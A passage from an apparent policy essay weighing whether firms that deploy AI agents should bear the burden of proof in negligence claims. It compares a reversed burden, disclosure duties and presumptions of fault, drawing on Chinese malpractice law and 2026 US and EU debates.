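The Chinese study of scans is the most relevant evidence for deployers. It measured the effect of losing a lawsuit, not of having the burden of proof, but a reversed burden would make more defendants lose.

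A defensive deployer might make its staff approve every action an agent takes, even harmless ones. This would make the agent slower and could make it more dangerous, since reviewers miss more after a long run of requests. Courts can discourage this by giving more weight to tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors than to the number of approvals. A firm might also stop using agents for difficult customers, as a doctor might avoid difficult patients, and better evidence rules would not prevent that.

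### Paper compliance

A firm can also produce documents that show care it never took. Reversing the burden would change a careless deployer's best strategy from keeping no records to falsifying them.

Patients alleged that the hospital had altered or forged records in 975 of the 13,620 Chinese cases in the study, or about 7%. These were only allegations, and most of the cases probably fell under the newer law. Chinese lawyers also told Liebman that doctors commonly falsified records. Hospitals had also done this before 2002, so the reversal did not create the problem, but it is unclear whether it made the problem worse.

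The error calculation gives a rough idea of how much forgery the proposal could tolerate. Suppose 40 of the 400 careless deployers win with false records. The reversal then produces 100 mistakes: 40 victims who lose and 60 careful deployers who pay. That is half the 200 mistakes the ordinary rule produces when evidence is poor. The advantage would disappear if 140 careless deployers won this way. Depositing hashes with an outsider makes it hard to rewrite a log after an accident, but a firm could still write a false risk assessment beforehand.

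### Whether disclosure would be enough

The fifth premise is the weakest. If good logs settle 90% of cases and claimants can get them, leaving the burden on claimants produces 40 mistakes and reversing it produces 60. Disclosure with the burden left on claimants is then better than reversal, unless turning away a victim is more than 1.5 times as bad as making a careful deployer pay.

Disclosure works only if the logs exist, though, and careless deployers have good reason to keep poor logs if the claimant has the burden of proof. If their poor logs mean that the evidence again settles only half of the cases against them, disclosure leaves 200 deserving victims without compensation.

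A legislature could respond by presuming fault whenever a deployer cannot produce a log it should have kept. Of the 200 victims, 160 would win because the log is missing, and the other 40 would lose because even a good log would not have settled their cases. Some careful deployers would also suffer. Suppose 15 of the 60 deployers whose cases remain open had lost their logs by accident.

| Rule | Deserving victims who lose | Careful deployers who pay | Total |
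|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, everyone keeps good logs | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Disclosure, careless deployers keep poor logs | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Disclosure, with a presumption if the log is missing | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Reversed burden | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The last two rules are nearly equal. The reversal turns away 40 fewer victims but makes 45 more careful deployers pay, so it does less harm if turning away a victim is more than 1.125 times as bad as making a careful deployer pay.

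China chose something close to the third rule in 2010. Under Article 58 of the Tort Liability Law, courts presume a hospital is at fault if it conceals, forges, alters, destroys or refuses to provide the relevant records, or if it breaks medical rules. Otherwise, the hospital doesn't have to prove anything.

A supporter of the full reversal could object that a presumption leads to arguments about what counts as a missing log. The logistics firm might produce a complete record of the agent's actions but leave out the supplier's emailed warning. Under a reversed burden, the gap would automatically count against the firm. With a presumption, the customer would first have to persuade the court that the firm should have kept the email with the log. A statute listing the required records would solve much of this problem but not all, since nobody can list every document that might matter.

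The choice also depends on how a country's courts handle evidence and proof. American and English claimants can already demand a wide range of documents, so it might be enough to require deployers to keep logs and to presume against them when logs are missing. Reversing the burden would help claimants much more in a country where judges rarely order disclosure and must be convinced before they find fault.

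### Who wants what in 2026

The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules makes the burden of proof more important, because lawsuits don't deter anyone if claimants can't win them. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was talking about the companies that create AI, so his position doesn't cover what a customer would have to prove against a firm that only uses an agent.

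In Europe, the dispute is about whether there is a gap to fill. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said repeatedly at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

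Several members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter liability, told Jahangir that these members see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Voss also thinks the Commission is not enforcing the AI Act firmly enough.

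Virkkunen may be right that the Act can prevent some accidents, but this does not answer the lawmakers' complaint. If the AI Office fined a developer, the customer whose records were deleted would receive none of the money. The Act also leaves the burden of proof in compensation claims to other laws.

Businesses have objected to much milder changes than a reversal, including California's AB 316, which left the burden on claimants. A reversed burden would at least answer the Singapore critics' complaint that strict liability does not reward good safeguards, since a deployer that proves it took care would pay nothing. It would do less for businesses that want to know in advance what the law requires, as the US Chamber of Commerce does in Colorado. The logistics firm could keep perfect records and still not know whether a judge would think it should have bought the €60,000 checking system.
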